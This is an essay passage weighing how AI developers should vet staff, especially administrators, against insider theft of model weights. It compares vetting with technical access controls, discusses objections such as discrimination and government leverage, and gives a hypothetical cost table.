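Anthropic's work in 2026 is the best evidence for relying on controls instead of vetting administrators. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company cut standing access, made its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. It could do this without knowing anything about an administrator's character, and the same measures work against impostors and AI agents. But they took months, and a developer can confirm its administrators' identities in the meantime.

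Technical controls do much less to protect what people know. RAND concluded in 2026 that cyber controls alone are insufficient to protect algorithmic insights, which reside partly in human expertise. This suggests using technical controls to restrain administrators and saving scarce vetting for researchers. That is a serious objection to vetting administrators first, and it grows stronger as the controls improve. But the compartments that RAND recommends also protect ideas, so vetting is not the only defence against researchers leaking them.

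Another objection is that executives can overrule administrators. Habryka worried that a senior executive at a cloud company could order staff to help steal a customer's weights. He estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year. The Anthropic employee doubted that executives would generally agree to it.

Formal authority has limits, too. In 2008 Terry Childs, the engineer who ran San Francisco's fibre-optic network, refused to give his managers the passwords, and handed them over only after his arrest, when the mayor visited him in jail. In any case, a developer has few senior executives, so vetting a dozen of them alongside the administrators would cause little delay. Somebody outside the management, such as a board committee, would have to judge the results.

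#### A list of targets

A list of the people who could do the most harm would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, and their vetting files would be even more useful because they record debts, affairs and relatives abroad. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records, affecting 21.5 million people. A developer that collects similar questionnaires from its administrators creates a similar target on a smaller scale.

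Many of these people describe their jobs on public networking sites, so keeping no list would not hide them for long. But a public profile rarely reveals who can sign code or reset a custodian's password, so the developer should guard the list as carefully as the weights and avoid badges, job titles or email groups that reveal who is on it. Nevo suggests that people who could "unilaterally undermine" the security of systems important to national security may eventually need special protection. He also wants clear procedures for AI staff to contact government agencies about threats and suspicious activity. Both measures would help administrators whom a foreign service had already identified.

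#### Staff shortages

Strict vetting could leave too few people to run the machines. Keeping two vetted people on shift at all hours takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, without allowing for illness or holidays. If three of a team of ten refused to answer questions about their finances, the company would have to relax the two-person rule or allow unvetted people to approve commands.

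Nevo wants screening that balances security with hiring efficiency. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting models that companies use internally, warns that security proposals will lead to further inaction if they ignore the cost of putting them into practice. It recommends asking staff how stricter rules would affect their work, and offering security teams counselling and flexible hours. A company could apply this to vetting by explaining the questions in advance and offering people who decline to answer an equally good job without privileged access. This would add to salary costs, but the company would avoid dismissing experienced administrators for not answering.

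#### Discrimination by origin

Vetting by national origin would exclude many of the people who build American AI. Just Security cites MacroPolo's finding that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. It argues that treating every foreign national as a presumptive risk would damage the lead that vetting is meant to protect, and that decisions should be based on a person's contacts and conduct.

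That is fairer than a rule about passports, but it would still burden immigrants more than others. An administrator who visits her parents in Shanghai every year has regular travel and continuing contacts, which are two of the warning signs in the export rules that Just Security recommends as a model. A developer could reduce the problem by treating declared family visits as ordinary and asking what has changed since the last check. It could also compare how often it refuses people of different origins who hold the same permissions, and investigate any large gap.

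#### Government leverage

If a developer's administrators need government approval, the government can use that requirement to put pressure on the developer. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 makes this concern realistic, and Just Security warns that any lab could face similar action over a future model.

Vetting administrators would give officials more leverage over a company than vetting researchers would. A company can postpone an experiment if an agency suspends the researcher in charge, but it can't run a cluster for long without the people who repair it. Slow approvals during a dispute could have the same effect as refusals.

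Just Security suggests that the government give only recommendations. The company would then presumably make the final decision, which would partly address this. Published criteria and a deadline for each recommendation would also help, but the company would still need its own vetting to fall back on.

### Three alternatives

Besides vetting administrators or researchers first, the developer could check everyone lightly, match the depth of vetting to each person's access, or spend the money on reducing access before it vets anyone in depth.

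A hypothetical developer has $2 million to spend and 4,000 staff, all equally likely to betray it. Its 500 administrators could each do 5 units of harm, its 1,000 researchers 1 unit and its other 2,500 employees 0.1 units, for a total of 3,750 units. A light check costs $500 per person and removes 4 per cent of that person's risk. Deep vetting an administrator costs another $10,000 and raises the reduction to 10 per cent. The $2 million could instead pay engineers to remove the widest permissions from 100 administrators, so that each could do only as much harm as a researcher.

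| How the developer spends $2 million | Units of risk removed |
|---|---|
| Light checks on all 4,000 staff | 150 |
| Light checks on administrators and researchers, and deep vetting of 125 administrators | 177.5 |
| Removing the widest permissions from 100 administrators | 400 |

Light checks do surprisingly well because they are cheap and cover everyone. They are also the natural defence against stolen identities, since an applicant could use one to get any job. But a light check would rarely expose a careful recruit of a foreign intelligence service, and much of the money is spent on checking people who could do little damage.

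Vetting by tier avoids that waste, which is why both Just Security and Thiergart and colleagues propose it. In the example, it removes more risk than checking everybody, mainly because the company stops paying to check the 2,500 people with little access. Deep vetting removes only 37.5 more units of risk for $1.25 million, so the result would look worse if investigations cost more or found less. With tiers, the company also doesn't have to decide whether administrators as a profession go first, since a code signer and a researcher who can copy the weights would both be in the top tier. It still has to choose among the people in that tier when the government can vet only a few of them.

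Reducing access comes out far ahead, but the table assumes it costs only $20,000 per administrator. Anthropic's effort suggests the real cost could be much higher. The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. If each engineer cost $400,000 a year, an invented figure, three months of their time would cost $15 million, enough for 1,500 deep investigations at the example's price. The comparison is only rough, because Anthropic's effort achieved much more than a cut in administrators' permissions.

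Reducing access could be worthwhile even at $15 million. Removing the widest permissions from 455 of the 500 administrators would remove 1,820 units (455 × 4), or about 121 per $1 million, compared with 75 for light checks on everybody and 30 for deep vetting of administrators. The benefit would also last longer, because permissions stay withdrawn if the company keeps checking, while a vetted administrator can turn against the company the following year.

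The developer would need to do some vetting before the reduction starts. Engineers who remove permissions, rebuild log-in systems and retire old machines need wide access while they do it, and many of them may be new to security work. The developer would have to confirm their identities before giving them that access, review their changes, and withdraw the access when they return to their old jobs.
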